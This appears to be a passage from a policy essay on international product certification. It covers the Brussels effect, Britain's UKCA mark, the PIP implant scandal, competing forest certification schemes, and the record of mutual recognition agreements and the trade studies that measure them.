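| Cheaper choice | One version, saving €500,000 | Two versions, saving €1,150,000 |

A patch with a different seal needs new tooling and tests, so the company sells the EU model everywhere. But the software developer can add a regional setting that turns off record-keeping outside the EU, which costs far less than storing the records.

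The size of the EU market affects whether the company sells there at all, but it doesn't appear in the formula. Once the company has decided to sell in the EU, higher sales elsewhere make a single version less attractive. The heart monitor company would switch to two versions if it expected to sell more than 225,000 patches outside the EU, so growth in other markets could weaken the Brussels effect even if Europe's market stayed the same size. Customers' preferences can have the opposite effect. If hospitals outside Europe would pay €3 more for the tougher seal, the net extra cost falls to €1 and the threshold rises to 900,000 patches.

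Making separate versions of software for different markets can be expensive. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes "early forking", in which a rule affects something so basic that the developer has to make two versions from an early stage and maintain both. This could happen with a rule about how a developer builds an AI model, but probably not with one about what appears on the screen.

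### Who certifies the single version

Even if it makes only one version, the Melbourne company may need several certificates. Suppose it sells its EU-compliant patch in Germany, Chile and Korea. The EU's requirements have spread to all three countries. Unless governments have agreed otherwise, the company still needs a notified body's certificate for Germany, and Chile and Korea may each require their own assessment. If it needs all three assessments and each costs €80,000 (also an invented figure), the company pays €240,000 to certify one design.

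The EU can therefore spread its requirements while notified bodies continue to assess goods for its own market. A country that copies an EU law might also copy the system of designated assessors, and then require its own assessors to check products that a notified body has already approved. The Brussels effect would then have spread the rule, but exporters would need an additional certificate.

### Britain's UKCA mark

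Another government can also accept the EU's marks and certificates, as Britain has done for many products. A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that the product meets EU requirements. After Brexit the British government wanted its own system, with rules it could change and assessors it had approved. It introduced the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark in England, Scotland and Wales on 1 January 2021, while Northern Ireland kept the CE mark under separate arrangements. British assessors lost their status as notified bodies, and the trade agreement with the EU did not restore it.

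The rules behind the two marks were almost identical at first, because Britain had copied EU product law into its own. Companies could sell the same design in both markets but faced a second set of paperwork and, for some goods, a second assessment. Manufacturers complained about paying twice to prove the same thing and about a shortage of British testing bodies. Some worried that foreign suppliers wouldn't bother to get a mark that was valid only in Great Britain. In the formula, the extra unit cost of following EU rules was about zero, so companies had nothing to gain from making a separate British version.

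The British government had planned to stop accepting the CE mark for most goods at the start of 2022. It postponed the deadline to 2023 and then to the end of 2024. In August 2023 it announced that it would drop the deadline for goods covered by 18 sets of regulations, including toys, machinery and radio equipment. Make UK, the manufacturers' organisation, welcomed the decision. The government added three more sets in early 2024, and the legislation took effect that October. The change did not cover medical devices or construction products, which had their own timetables. Companies can still use the UKCA mark.

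For the products covered, Britain accepts certificates from EU notified bodies, but the EU does not accept certificates from British bodies in return. The size of the EU market, along with lobbying by companies that already had the CE mark, explains this better than accreditation networks, which can't explain it because British and European accreditation bodies recognise each other's work.

Still, Britain was an easy test for Bradford's theory because it started with the EU's rules and its supply chains already depended on the CE mark. A country with different rules and well-established certifiers of its own would give up more by accepting EU certificates. Britain may also change its policy, since a 2025 act lets ministers follow future changes in EU product rules or depart from them.

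### Objections and replies

Companies split their products more often than the best-known examples suggest. Bradford's own examples include DVDs, which have regional codes, and cars, which manufacturers build with different technologies to meet different countries' emissions standards. Perkins and Neumayer, however, think carmakers have strong reasons to standardise. Both views could be right if companies share most of a car's design across markets and vary the exhaust system. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports a similar mixture of stricter rules and continued differences between countries.

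Bradford can fairly reply that the theory predicts a single version only if making separate versions for different markets is costly. But this makes the theory hard to test. If a single version always counts as a success and separate versions always show that a condition was missing, no evidence could count against the theory. A proper test would estimate the cost of making separate versions before the company decides whether to do so.

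Governments also change what they copy. Almada points out that some lack the expertise to apply complicated EU rules, while others avoid following Brussels because they want to develop their own approach. EU rules also may not be the strictest in every respect, so a company that meets them may still fall short elsewhere. Bradford answers that the de facto effect doesn't require other governments to adopt EU rules, since companies can follow them worldwide anyway. That argument works better for products than for certificates. If Chile copied most of the EU's rules for heart monitors but required a longer battery test, the Melbourne company could design one patch to meet both sets of rules, but its EU certificate wouldn't show that the patch had passed the longer test.

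Another objection is that governments learn from each other and no single market leads. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this theory, regulators facing an uncertain problem try different approaches, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work. The EU is one participant among several and changes its own rules in response to others. Crum thinks this describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does, although real cases may fall between the two.

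Defenders of the Brussels effect can reply that learning between governments doesn't explain why companies adopt rules they dislike. But the California case fits both theories, since carmakers responded to the size of the market while Congress used the state to test rules. The order of events would help distinguish the theories. Bradford expects companies to change their products first and then lobby for matching laws at home. If governments mainly learn from each other, officials would study the results abroad before they legislate, and the EU would sometimes borrow rules from other governments.

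## The case that certification splinters

There are two reasons to doubt that the Melbourne company will need fewer certificates every year, as it would if accreditation made foreign certificates credible and large markets drew everyone's rules together. First, governments are reluctant to give up control of certification, because they take the blame when a product hurts people and because standards and testing make money for domestic firms. Second, where governments leave certification to private bodies, rival schemes compete for the same customers and gain little by honouring each other's certificates.

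### The PIP breast implants

A regulator that accepts a foreign certificate also accepts the risk that the certifier made a mistake. If the product hurts people, they will be in the regulator's own country, and they will want to know why it let the product in.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, made silicone breast implants and sold most of them abroad. It needed a notified body's certificate to put the CE mark on the implants, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a well-known German certifier. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and later its design file, which described a medical-grade silicone gel. But PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

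TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. The auditors never examined business records or had implants tested, according to the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The German patient who brought the case argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on any sign that a device might break the rules. A certifier could therefore meet all its routine duties under EU law and still miss a fraud of this size. In 2021, however, the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent.

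French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone gel in PIP's implants in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women in about 65 countries had PIP implants. A single certificate had allowed the company to sell them throughout the EU, and no member state could demand a second one. The silicone implants never reached the American market. The FDA had inspected the factory in 2000 to check a different PIP implant, filled with salt water, and had sent the company a warning letter about poor manufacturing. This gives some support to regulators who insist on doing their own inspections, though the FDA did not find industrial silicone.

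The EU responded by tightening the checks. In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples, and arranged for multinational teams to inspect the notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took full effect in 2021, required a surprise audit at least every five years and added an expert review of the clinical evidence for some of the riskiest implants. But no member state regained the right to demand its own certificate. The EU could repair a shared system because it had common laws, a court and power over the certifiers. A regulator in Brazil had none of these, and could reasonably have decided to do more of its own checking.

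### Standards and testing as income

Safety can be a legitimate reason to refuse foreign products, but it can also be a pretext. In 1986 a Japanese consumer-safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli (2010) report in *Standards for global markets* that Japan's young ski industry had asked for the standard and that the committee had kept foreign firms out of its meetings. The American and European governments complained under the trade rules of the time. Japan backed down, but by then the ski season was nearly over.

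Some organizations benefit from repeated testing too. A carmaker that has to crash-test the same model for two regulators pays two sets of fees, and a laboratory that depends on those fees is unlikely to campaign against the second test. Many American standards bodies also depend on selling their standards, so they lose money when an international standard replaces one of theirs.

The larger question for manufacturers is whose existing practice becomes the international standard, because everyone else has to pay to change. Büthe and Mattli surveyed 1,385 firms in the United States and four European countries in 2001 and 2002. Among European firms, 93% thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms.

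Büthe and Mattli trace Europe's advantage over the United States in international standard-setting to how each side organises itself at home. Drafts at ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, become more specific at each stage, and committees rarely reopen what they have settled, so a firm has to hear about a proposal early and its country has to present a single position. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells firms about proposals and collects their opinions. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which tend to share such news only with their paying members. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which firms could influence the text, 83% of European firms had usually heard of a new standard, against fewer than 70% of American ones. The first drafts were also closer to European practice. In finance, the United States has the advantage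 because its institutions are better organised, as Büthe and Mattli explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011).

This gives the losing side a motive to keep its own standards, but the survey is weak evidence that it does. Two-thirds of the American firms said they rarely asked the Commerce Department to step in, and large developing countries were adopting the international standards, which left American exporters little choice but to follow. The answers are also 25 years old and come from firms in only five industries.

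### When large markets disagree

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) helps predict when governments will keep their own rules. In an essay drawn from the book, part of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Drezner argues that agreement among the governments with the largest markets, which in 2007 meant the United States and the EU, is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules.

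The argument rests on comparing two quantities. Let *b* be what a government gains if both sides use the same rules, and *a* what it would cost that government and its firms to switch to the other side's rules. In a simplified version with no compromise available, there are three possibilities:

- If *b* > *a* for both governments, they will agree, after some haggling over who has to switch.
- If *b* > *a* for only one of them, that one gives way.
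- If *a* > *b* for both, each keeps its own rules.

Drezner thinks globalisation raises *b* but hardly changes *a*. The cost of switching is highest where people can't easily move to another line of work, as in farming, because they will fight rule changes instead.

Genetically modified food is Drezner's example of the third possibility. American and European rules differed from the start, neither government persuaded the other, and the rest of the world divided between the two models. Bradford observes that some American farmers plant only crops the EU has approved, which is compatible with this division because the American government kept its rules. In a separate paper, Drezner predicts that competition will bring partial convergence of this kind when great powers can't agree.

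Ann Florini, who replied to Drezner in the same issue of Cato Unbound, objected that Asia's rise would soon make a world run by Washington and Brussels obsolete. She was right, but that may strengthen Drezner's case. He has since counted China among the great powers, and agreement among three is harder than between two, especially now that governments exclude some foreign laboratories on security grounds. Florini also objected that governments are no longer the only regulators, but forestry certification divided even though private bodies wrote the rules.

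### Two labels for wood

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio failed to agree on a forest treaty. The next year, environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests and lets companies label the wood. FSC members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so the timber industry can't outvote everyone else. National FSC standards must follow a common set of principles.

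Many of Europe's small forest owners disliked this arrangement. A family with twenty hectares faced audit costs better suited to a large estate, and many owners thought environmental groups had too much say over their land. In 1999 owners' associations founded a rival scheme, Pan European Forest Certification. It later spread to other continents and became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC).

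PEFC works from the bottom up. A national group writes its own scheme and submits it, an independent assessor compares it with PEFC's international benchmark, and PEFC's members vote on whether to endorse it. Wood certified under an endorsed scheme can then carry the PEFC label in any country. PEFC (2026) reports that members endorsed the Turkish and Lithuanian schemes in 2025, and that 51 countries now have one. PEFC is therefore a fairly successful recognition network in its own right. The American timber industry started one of its members, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). SFI's 145 million hectares in Canada and the United States make up about half of PEFC's certified area, according to PEFC (2025).

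| | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| Certified forest, 2025 | 171.4 million hectares | 296.0 million hectares |
| Change during 2025 | +7.4% | −0.4% |
| Chain-of-custody certificates | 68,037 | 13,977 |

A chain-of-custody certificate lets a sawmill, printer or furniture maker pass on the claim that its wood came from a certified forest. PEFC certifies far more forest than FSC, but FSC has almost five times as many of these certificates, which suggests that buyers ask for FSC more often. The FSC figures come from FSC (2026).

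FSC and PEFC do not recognise each other's certificates, so a printer can't count PEFC wood as FSC-certified, however well the forest is managed. Timber companies called for mutual recognition in the early 2000s, but environmental groups in FSC opposed it because they considered PEFC's rules too weak and too much under landowners' control. FSC also has a commercial reason not to recognise PEFC, because its label is worth more to forest owners if buyers can't get the same assurance elsewhere. PEFC has recently moved slightly towards recognition, with a draft standard for construction projects that would count wood from "other recognised certification schemes" towards one of its thresholds.

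Some owners pay for both FSC and PEFC certificates, so adding the two schemes' totals counts their land twice. FAO's *Indicator 15.2.1*, from the UN's food and agriculture agency, puts all certified forest at 397 million hectares in 2024. The UN's notes on the method explain that the schemes report their shared land, so it can be counted only once. PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025) gives 297 million hectares for the same year, and FSC's reported growth implies about 160 million. These add up to 457 million, so around 60 million hectares, or 15% of the world's certified forest, must have had both certificates. Textile Exchange, an industry group, estimates that 1.5% of all forests had both, which is about the same area.

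The two schemes jointly estimated the shared area at about 95 million hectares in mid-2020, according to BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC*. Russia's war in Ukraine probably explains much of the fall. FAO links a sharp drop in certified forest in 2023 mainly to conflict-related suspensions in Europe. The proportion, which was 16.5% in mid-2017 according to FSC UK's *Global joint FSC and PEFC certification figures*, has changed less. Most owners choose only one scheme.

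### Why countries chose differently

In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom compared support for FSC in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. Forest companies were more open to FSC if they exported to places where retailers and campaigners demanded it. Ownership also mattered, because a few large companies are easier to pressure than thousands of families backed by a strong association. In Sweden, which had both kinds of owner, the big exporters joined FSC, while the small owners' associations walked out of the talks and helped to create PEFC.

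Later evidence broadly fits this account. Bösch (2025), in *How can we explain the uneven uptake of forest certification*, analysed 150 countries from 2002 to 2020 and found that those sending a larger share of their forest exports to Europe had more certified forest. Countries with more environmental groups tended to have more FSC forest and less PEFC forest. These are correlations, and campaigners may also go where FSC is already strong. In Germany, where small owners are numerous, PEFC covered 79.3% of woodland in 2024 and FSC 10.9%, according to *Indicator* (2025) from Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. FSC's share fell by almost four percentage points that year, mainly because one state, Hesse, withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of public forest.

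### Did competition weaken the rules?

Competition between forest certification schemes seems to have made them stricter rather than more lenient, at least in part. SFI at first let American companies report on themselves and later brought in independent audits. Christine Overdevest argues in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) that public comparisons with FSC pushed its competitors to tighten their rules. FSC also created simpler procedures for small forests, whose owners had been among its main critics. It had 606 certificates of that kind in 2025, 21% more than a year earlier.

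How far the rules have converged depends on what one measures. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore, 2020) separates the range of subjects a standard covers from how specific its requirements are and what level of performance it requires. A scheme can add a chapter on wildlife without setting any limits on logging. Even so, the rules of rival schemes have probably come closer together since the 1990s. That is evidence against a race to the bottom, but it is poor evidence against splintering because the schemes still don't accept each other's certificates.

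A better objection is that the same certifier can audit a forest for both FSC and PEFC in one visit. It needs separate approval for each, because FSC relies on a specialised accreditation body and PEFC on national ones. In Britain, both schemes also use a single woodland standard. The government indicator *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes* notes that many British woodlands have both certificates. For their owners, the split may mean little more than an extra fee and some paperwork.

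Buyers can also make the split matter less by accepting either label. For example, the American green-building scheme LEED now gives credit for PEFC wood. This helps a sawmill that sells to builders, but not one whose customer insists on FSC.

### What would count against splintering

A longer list of schemes is not enough to show that certification is splintering, and some observations would be good evidence that it isn't:

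- FSC and PEFC, or rivals in another industry, begin to accept each other's certificates without a second assessment. A forest with both certificates doesn't count, since its owner has paid twice.
- Regulators accept foreign certificates for products that can kill people, and go on accepting them after a scandal like PIP. The EU's members did this, but they share a legislature and a court, so the same behaviour between countries without common institutions would be more telling.
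- A government whose firms lost the argument at ISO adopts the resulting standard anyway and stops requiring its own tests.
- Exporters need fewer assessments for the same product than they did ten years earlier, even though the number of schemes has grown.

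## Do regulators accept certificates issued abroad?

Governments promise to accept foreign certificates much more often than they actually accept them. In 2016, Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) but could learn little about how well most of them worked, because governments rarely report on their use. They also examined 99 trade agreements. Nearly half encouraged the parties to accept each other's test results and certificates. About a third encouraged them to treat each other's rules as equivalent, usually as a goal rather than an obligation.

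A long list of agreements is therefore poor evidence that regulators rely on foreign certificates. The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU is more informative, because it covered six industries, other governments copied it, and its failures are unusually well documented.

### How an MRA works

Under an MRA, the exporting country chooses the assessors and the importing country keeps its own rules. The text of the 1998 agreement, *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, sets out the procedure. Suppose a laboratory in Texas wants to certify radio equipment for sale in the EU:

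1. An American agency named in the agreement checks that the laboratory can apply the EU's requirements, and designates it.
2. Regulators on both sides use a transition period to build confidence in each other's methods. Each industry has its own period, and the duty to accept certificates begins only if it ends successfully.
3. The EU has 60 days to confirm or oppose the laboratory. If it confirms, the laboratory joins the list for that industry. The EU can keep it off the list by contesting its competence with documented evidence, and a joint committee may then order a check.
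4. The EU accepts the laboratory's certificates, as long as the laboratory assessed the equipment against EU rules.
5. The American agency keeps auditing the laboratory. If the EU comes to doubt the laboratory's work, it can challenge it in writing and give reasons. Officials from both sides have ten days to settle the matter, and a higher committee then has another ten. If they still disagree, the EU can have the laboratory suspended anyway.

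The last step strongly protects the importing side. The higher committee decides unanimously, but if it deadlocks over whether to suspend a laboratory, the side that raised the complaint prevails and the laboratory is suspended. The suspension lasts until both sides agree on the laboratory's future. Certificates it issued earlier normally remain valid, unless a regulator objects on grounds such as safety.

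Each side may set its own level of safety, and its regulators may ban or recall a dangerous product immediately, provided they explain why to the other side within 15 days. Either side can leave the agreement with six months' notice. On paper, a regulator gives up little besides the choice of who does the assessment, but some American regulators were unwilling to give that up.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

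By the early 1990s the EU was removing technical barriers between its members, and American exporters feared being left outside the single market. This fear gave rise to the idea of mutual recognition between the US and the EU. Chief executives from both sides formed a lobby group with the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates of the savings from mutual recognition exceeded $1.5 billion. The Official Journal's *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1999) records that the two sides signed in London on 18 May 1998 and that the agreement took effect that December.

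Each industry had its own annex and transition period. The table shows the situation Correia de Brito and colleagues described in 2016.

| Annex | Planned transition | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Working since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 24 months | Working since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Began in June 2000, unused since 2006 |
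| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never began |
| Inspections of medicine factories | 3 years | Never began |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Defunct since 2003 |

Telecoms equipment was the easiest case, because manufacturers sold it worldwide and increasingly built it to international standards. The electrical safety annex failed after a dispute with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. EU law let American exporters declare for themselves that most electrical goods were safe, whereas European exporters needed a certificate from an OSHA-approved laboratory. The annex was supposed to correct this imbalance by letting European authorities choose some of those laboratories.

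OSHA received applications from 15 EU countries, largely in languages other than English, which the EU had passed on without much review. OSHA rejected a number of them because of missing information or the language. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, although the annex said it would rely on European authorities for that. In October 2000 it began asking for a fee to cover its costs. The European Commission thought this broke the letter and the spirit of the agreement. Both sides seem to have been at fault, since translating the applications would not have been hard and a functioning joint committee could have dealt with the missing information.

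The dispute with the FDA went deeper. The agency certified even low-risk medical devices, many of which European manufacturers could declare compliant themselves, and the two sides sorted devices into risk classes differently. For medicines, the annex covered only factory inspections, but the negotiators couldn't agree on one definition of good manufacturing practice, so they printed both. The FDA wanted to study each member state's laws and inspectors separately, with joint training and inspections, before it relied on any of them. It also complained that it had no extra money for this work. One FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission to help the trade balance.

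By 2016 only two of the six annexes were working. They covered about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected to cover, measured by 1995 trade in the five industries other than boats. The EU had insisted on several of the failed annexes to balance the ones that American exporters wanted. Tariff negotiators normally make such trades, but OSHA and the FDA had their own legal duties and no particular reason to care whether the package was balanced.

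This fits poorly with Drezner's theory, in which governments keep their own rules because switching is burdensome. An MRA requires no one to switch, so agreement should have been easy. The obstacles here were the demands on regulators' time and their loss of control over assessors, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

The boats annex failed because the industry already had an alternative. American exporters needed a certificate from a European notified body, and their American certifiers already subcontracted this work to European certifiers they knew well. They saw little point in designating new bodies, and the annex fell out of use after the EU added rules on noise and emissions in the mid-2000s. Exporters can therefore avoid repeating tests even where governments have failed to agree, as long as the certifiers have their own arrangement.

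Other EU agreements also had mixed results. Canada wanted control over European assessors of medical devices, and the electrical annex with Japan took effect, but apparently no one designated an assessor under it. The agreements with Australia and New Zealand worked in all five of their industries, though they didn't cover much trade. In 2004 the Commission reviewed its policy and concluded that confidence was hardest to build where the two sides' rules differed substantially.

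### Medicine factories, at the second attempt

The EU and the United States revived the annex on medicine factories by rewriting it in 2017, so the 2016 count is out of date. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to an equivalent standard, and on 1 November the new terms took effect with a first group of European countries that the FDA had approved. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the dates on which the others followed. Slovakia was the last of today's 27 member states to be included, on 11 July 2019.

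EU countries no longer duplicate FDA inspections of factories in the United States, and they expect the FDA to rely on their inspections in the same way. Either side may still inspect in exceptional cases. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to repeat quality tests on medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer did them there and each batch comes with a certificate.

The agreement expanded to cover veterinary medicines in May 2023, although the FDA took another three years to approve every member state's authority for those. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections of factories in other countries, such as India or China. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency has similar agreements in force with Switzerland and Britain.

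The second attempt probably worked because the FDA got what it had asked for in the first. It assessed the national authorities one by one, and the agreement could start with a few of them instead of waiting for all. EMA also credits years of joint pilot projects. The new terms do not cover approval of the medicines themselves, and human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma remain outside the part of the agreement that is in effect.

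This is some of the best evidence that regulators will rely on foreign assessments of products that can kill people, even without a common legislature or court. But the inspectors work for governments. The FDA has agreed to trust its counterparts in Paris and Bratislava, which is easier than trusting a private certifier that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Britain is also relying on a government body when it accepts Australian certificates for heart monitors, because the Australian regulator issues them.

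### When the rules match first

Ships' equipment caused much less trouble than electrical goods or medicines. The EU and the United States already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, and in 2004 they signed a separate agreement covering some 49 types of equipment. A manufacturer with a certificate from a European notified body can sell these products in the United States without more tests, and a US Coast Guard certificate works the same way in Europe. Correia de Brito and colleagues think the agreement was relatively easy to conclude because the hard negotiations had already happened at the IMO.

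In this case, an international standard spread first, and regulators then began accepting foreign certificates. Acceptance doesn't always follow, though. The FDA has adopted ISO 13485 but still sends its own inspectors. Common rules seem to remove one reason for refusing a foreign certificate but leave regulators free to refuse it for other reasons.

Regulators may accept certificates issued abroad, and Switzerland is the clearest example. The *Agreement between the European Community and the Swiss Confederation on mutual recognition*, published in the Official Journal in 2002, came to cover about twenty product groups. Correia de Brito and colleagues called it the widest and most ambitious mutual recognition agreement in the world. Switzerland had copied the relevant EU rules, and its standards bodies and accreditation service belonged to the European networks.

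When the EU's Medical Device Regulation took full effect on 26 May 2021, Switzerland had matching rules ready, but the EU would not update the medical device chapter of the two sides' mutual recognition agreement without a wider treaty on their relations. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty the same day. The EU stopped recognising certificates from Swiss assessors of medical devices, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative inside the EU and change their labels, like manufacturers from other countries outside the EU. Switzerland went on accepting devices with EU certificates.

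The EU withheld recognition to gain leverage in a larger negotiation, although nobody had found that Swiss assessors had become less competent. Accreditation therefore could not restore recognition. In December 2024, negotiators settled a package of agreements intended to update the mutual recognition agreement (MRA), but the package needs Swiss approval to take effect, and voters may have the final say.

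### Australia and New Zealand

Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, Australia and New Zealand accept goods made to each other's rules, unless the product is on a list of exceptions. The importing country assumes that the other's rules protect people well enough, so it is up to the regulator to object.

Many of the products that cause trouble elsewhere are exempt. The special exemptions for medical products, hazardous chemicals, radio devices, road vehicles and gas appliances became permanent in 2010, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. The wireless heart monitor would fall under two of these exemptions, since it is both a medical product and a radio device. If a state or national government temporarily bans some other product, ministers from the participating governments have to decide whether a common standard is needed, and a two-thirds majority can impose one on all of them.

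Similar incomes, a common legal tradition and long trust all helped Australia and New Zealand, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Canada and the United States had much the same advantages and did not even attempt mutual recognition of rules when they negotiated free trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues put more weight on Australian politics. In 1990 Australia's states had such different rules that their leaders complained of being less integrated than the countries of Europe. The states agreed to recognise each other's rules as part of a campaign to raise productivity, and New Zealand later joined their system. New Zealand also takes part in the councils where Australian governments settle disputes, an unusual privilege for a foreign country.

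Australia's Productivity Commission concluded in 2009 that the arrangement had increased trade in goods between Australia and New Zealand. The Commission relied on examples and qualitative evidence, and more of its examples came from trade between Australian states than from trade with New Zealand. It also heard complaints that regulators applied the principle inconsistently.

### How much trade recognition creates

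Economists usually study these agreements with a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries should trade from things like their size and the distance between them. They then check whether countries with an agreement trade more than predicted. OECD's *Trade and economic effects of IRC* (2019) (the initials stand for international regulatory co-operation) applied such a model to trade agreements between 1995 and 2013. In slightly simplified form, its equation is:

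*X* = exp(*a* + *b* + *c* + β₁*T* + β₂*R*)

Here *X* is one country's exports to another in a given year. The term *a* stands for everything about the exporter in that year, *b* for everything about the importer, and *c* for lasting features of the pair, such as distance or a shared language. *T* is 1 if the two have a trade agreement and 0 if they don't. *R* is 1 if their agreement also provides for recognizing each other's conformity assessments.

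The estimate of β₂ was 0.120, which means recognition is associated with about 12.75% more trade (*e*^0.120 ≈ 1.1275). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.061 and a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 27%. Much of the effect also seemed to arrive with a delay, which makes sense if companies need time to find out about an agreement and use it.

The same study found no statistically significant effect for two deeper commitments, harmonising technical rules and recognising the other side's rules. But their estimates, 0.096 and 0.086, were not far below the 0.120 for accepting certificates, and all three have wide margins of error, so the study doesn't show that accepting certificates works better.

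Recognition was associated with roughly 53% more trade in food and farm products, compared with 13% for manufactured goods, and had no significant effect on the category that includes machinery and electrical equipment, or on vehicles or medical instruments. These differences are harder to explain because governments sign MRAs mostly for telecoms equipment, electronics and medicine factories, and hardly ever for vegetables. The OECD suggests that agreements with strong provisions on technical barriers tend to have strong provisions on other subjects too, so the effects attributed to recognition may come from something else.

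*Harmonization and mutual recognition*, an earlier draft by Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012), compared the two approaches more directly, using trade in manufactured goods from 1995 to 2008. It separated provisions on standards from provisions on conformity assessment. Common standards appeared to increase trade slightly more than mutual recognition of standards did. For conformity assessment, mutual recognition increased trade, while harmonising the procedures appeared to reduce it. This is plausible because two countries can use identical procedures and still require an exporter to complete them in both.

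The size of the effect is much less plausible. Taken literally, the coefficient of 0.980 on recognition of conformity assessment means that trade is more than two and a half times as high with recognition, which is far too large an increase to come from savings on tests and certificates. The model controlled for distance but not for other lasting ties between countries, and countries with close ties are more likely to sign agreements. Orefice and colleagues then used a second method to test whether agreements made more difference in industries with many complaints about technical barriers. The result for recognition of conformity assessment held, but the one for common standards turned negative in one version, so the draft's ranking of the two approaches is not very secure.

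Even the OECD's more careful model can't fully solve this problem. It controls for ties between countries that don't change over time, but if two governments sign an agreement because trade between them is already growing quickly, the model will attribute to the agreement growth that would have happened anyway. These studies also mostly record a treaty's terms. A researcher who coded the 1998 EU–US agreement from its text would count six industries with recognition, although only two had it for most of the period.

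Some earlier studies looked at MRAs themselves instead of clauses in trade agreements. Baller (2007) examined medical devices and telecoms equipment. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues' summary, MRAs encouraged companies in both industries to start exporting, but increased existing exporters' sales only for medical devices. A study of the EU's agreement with Australia found no effect, though it covered only the first two or three years and rather little trade.

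Companies in countries outside an agreement may lose sales to those inside it. Chen and Mattoo (2008) found that MRAs increased trade between the parties, but that exports from other countries, mainly poorer ones, tended to fall if an MRA covered only goods made by the parties. Few MRAs contain this restriction. Reyes (2012) suggested a different cause after studying how American electronics firms responded when the EU adopted international standards. More of these firms began exporting to Europe, and exporters from poorer countries may have struggled with the added competition. If so, they could lose sales even under an agreement open to everyone.

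Harmonising with a rich partner can also reduce trade among poorer countries. Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot (2012) studied Mediterranean countries that aligned themselves with the EU. They found that harmonising assessment procedures was associated with less trade with other developing countries, a difference as large as a 38% tariff would have caused.

### Easiest where least needed

MRAs may have modest effects partly because governments sign them for products where there is little left to gain. Regulators are least willing to rely on foreign certification for cars, chemicals and medicines, which have the strictest rules and the highest technical barriers. They are more willing to do so for products that are less dangerous or already follow international standards, but those products were easier to export to begin with. In 1998, the year it signed the agreement, the EU decided to let manufacturers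 of telecoms equipment declare their own compliance. This made the telecoms annex, the agreement's most successful, much less important to American exporters.

Differences between the rules seem to cost exporters more than repeated assessment does, and an MRA leaves those differences in place. One set of estimates from 2009 put the cost of technical barriers in electrical goods at 6.5% of the value of transatlantic trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues think OSHA's extra certification could account for no more than about 2 percentage points of that. The barriers cost around 20% in telecoms and information technology, even though the MRA was working. These are rough figures for broad industries, and they leave out the cost of delay, which can be serious for a product that will be obsolete in a year.

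MRAs also take up officials' time, and some governments have found ways to accept foreign certificates with less work. Japan approved certain foreign assessors without asking for anything in return, although it had recognised only seven when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote. Hong Kong accepted every assessor of telecoms equipment that its partners had approved under an Asia-Pacific arrangement. Britain's acceptance of the CE mark is also one-sided. A government can accept certificates this way quickly if it already trusts the assessors, but its own exporters gain nothing abroad.

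### Cars, cybersecurity and the deals of 2025

The EU and the United States returned to the subject in August 2025, in a trade deal that was mainly about tariffs. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) says that, for cars, they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". They also promised to make conformity assessment easier in other, unnamed industries and to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity.

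The EU confirmed that American assessors could become notified bodies for all the main requirements of its radio equipment law, including those on cybersecurity. This builds on the 1998 telecoms annex, one of the two annexes that had worked all along.

The promise on cars was much more ambitious, because it concerned the rules themselves. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars without an authority's approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. The EU would therefore have no American government certificate to accept, and would be relying on a manufacturer's own statement that a car meets foreign rules.

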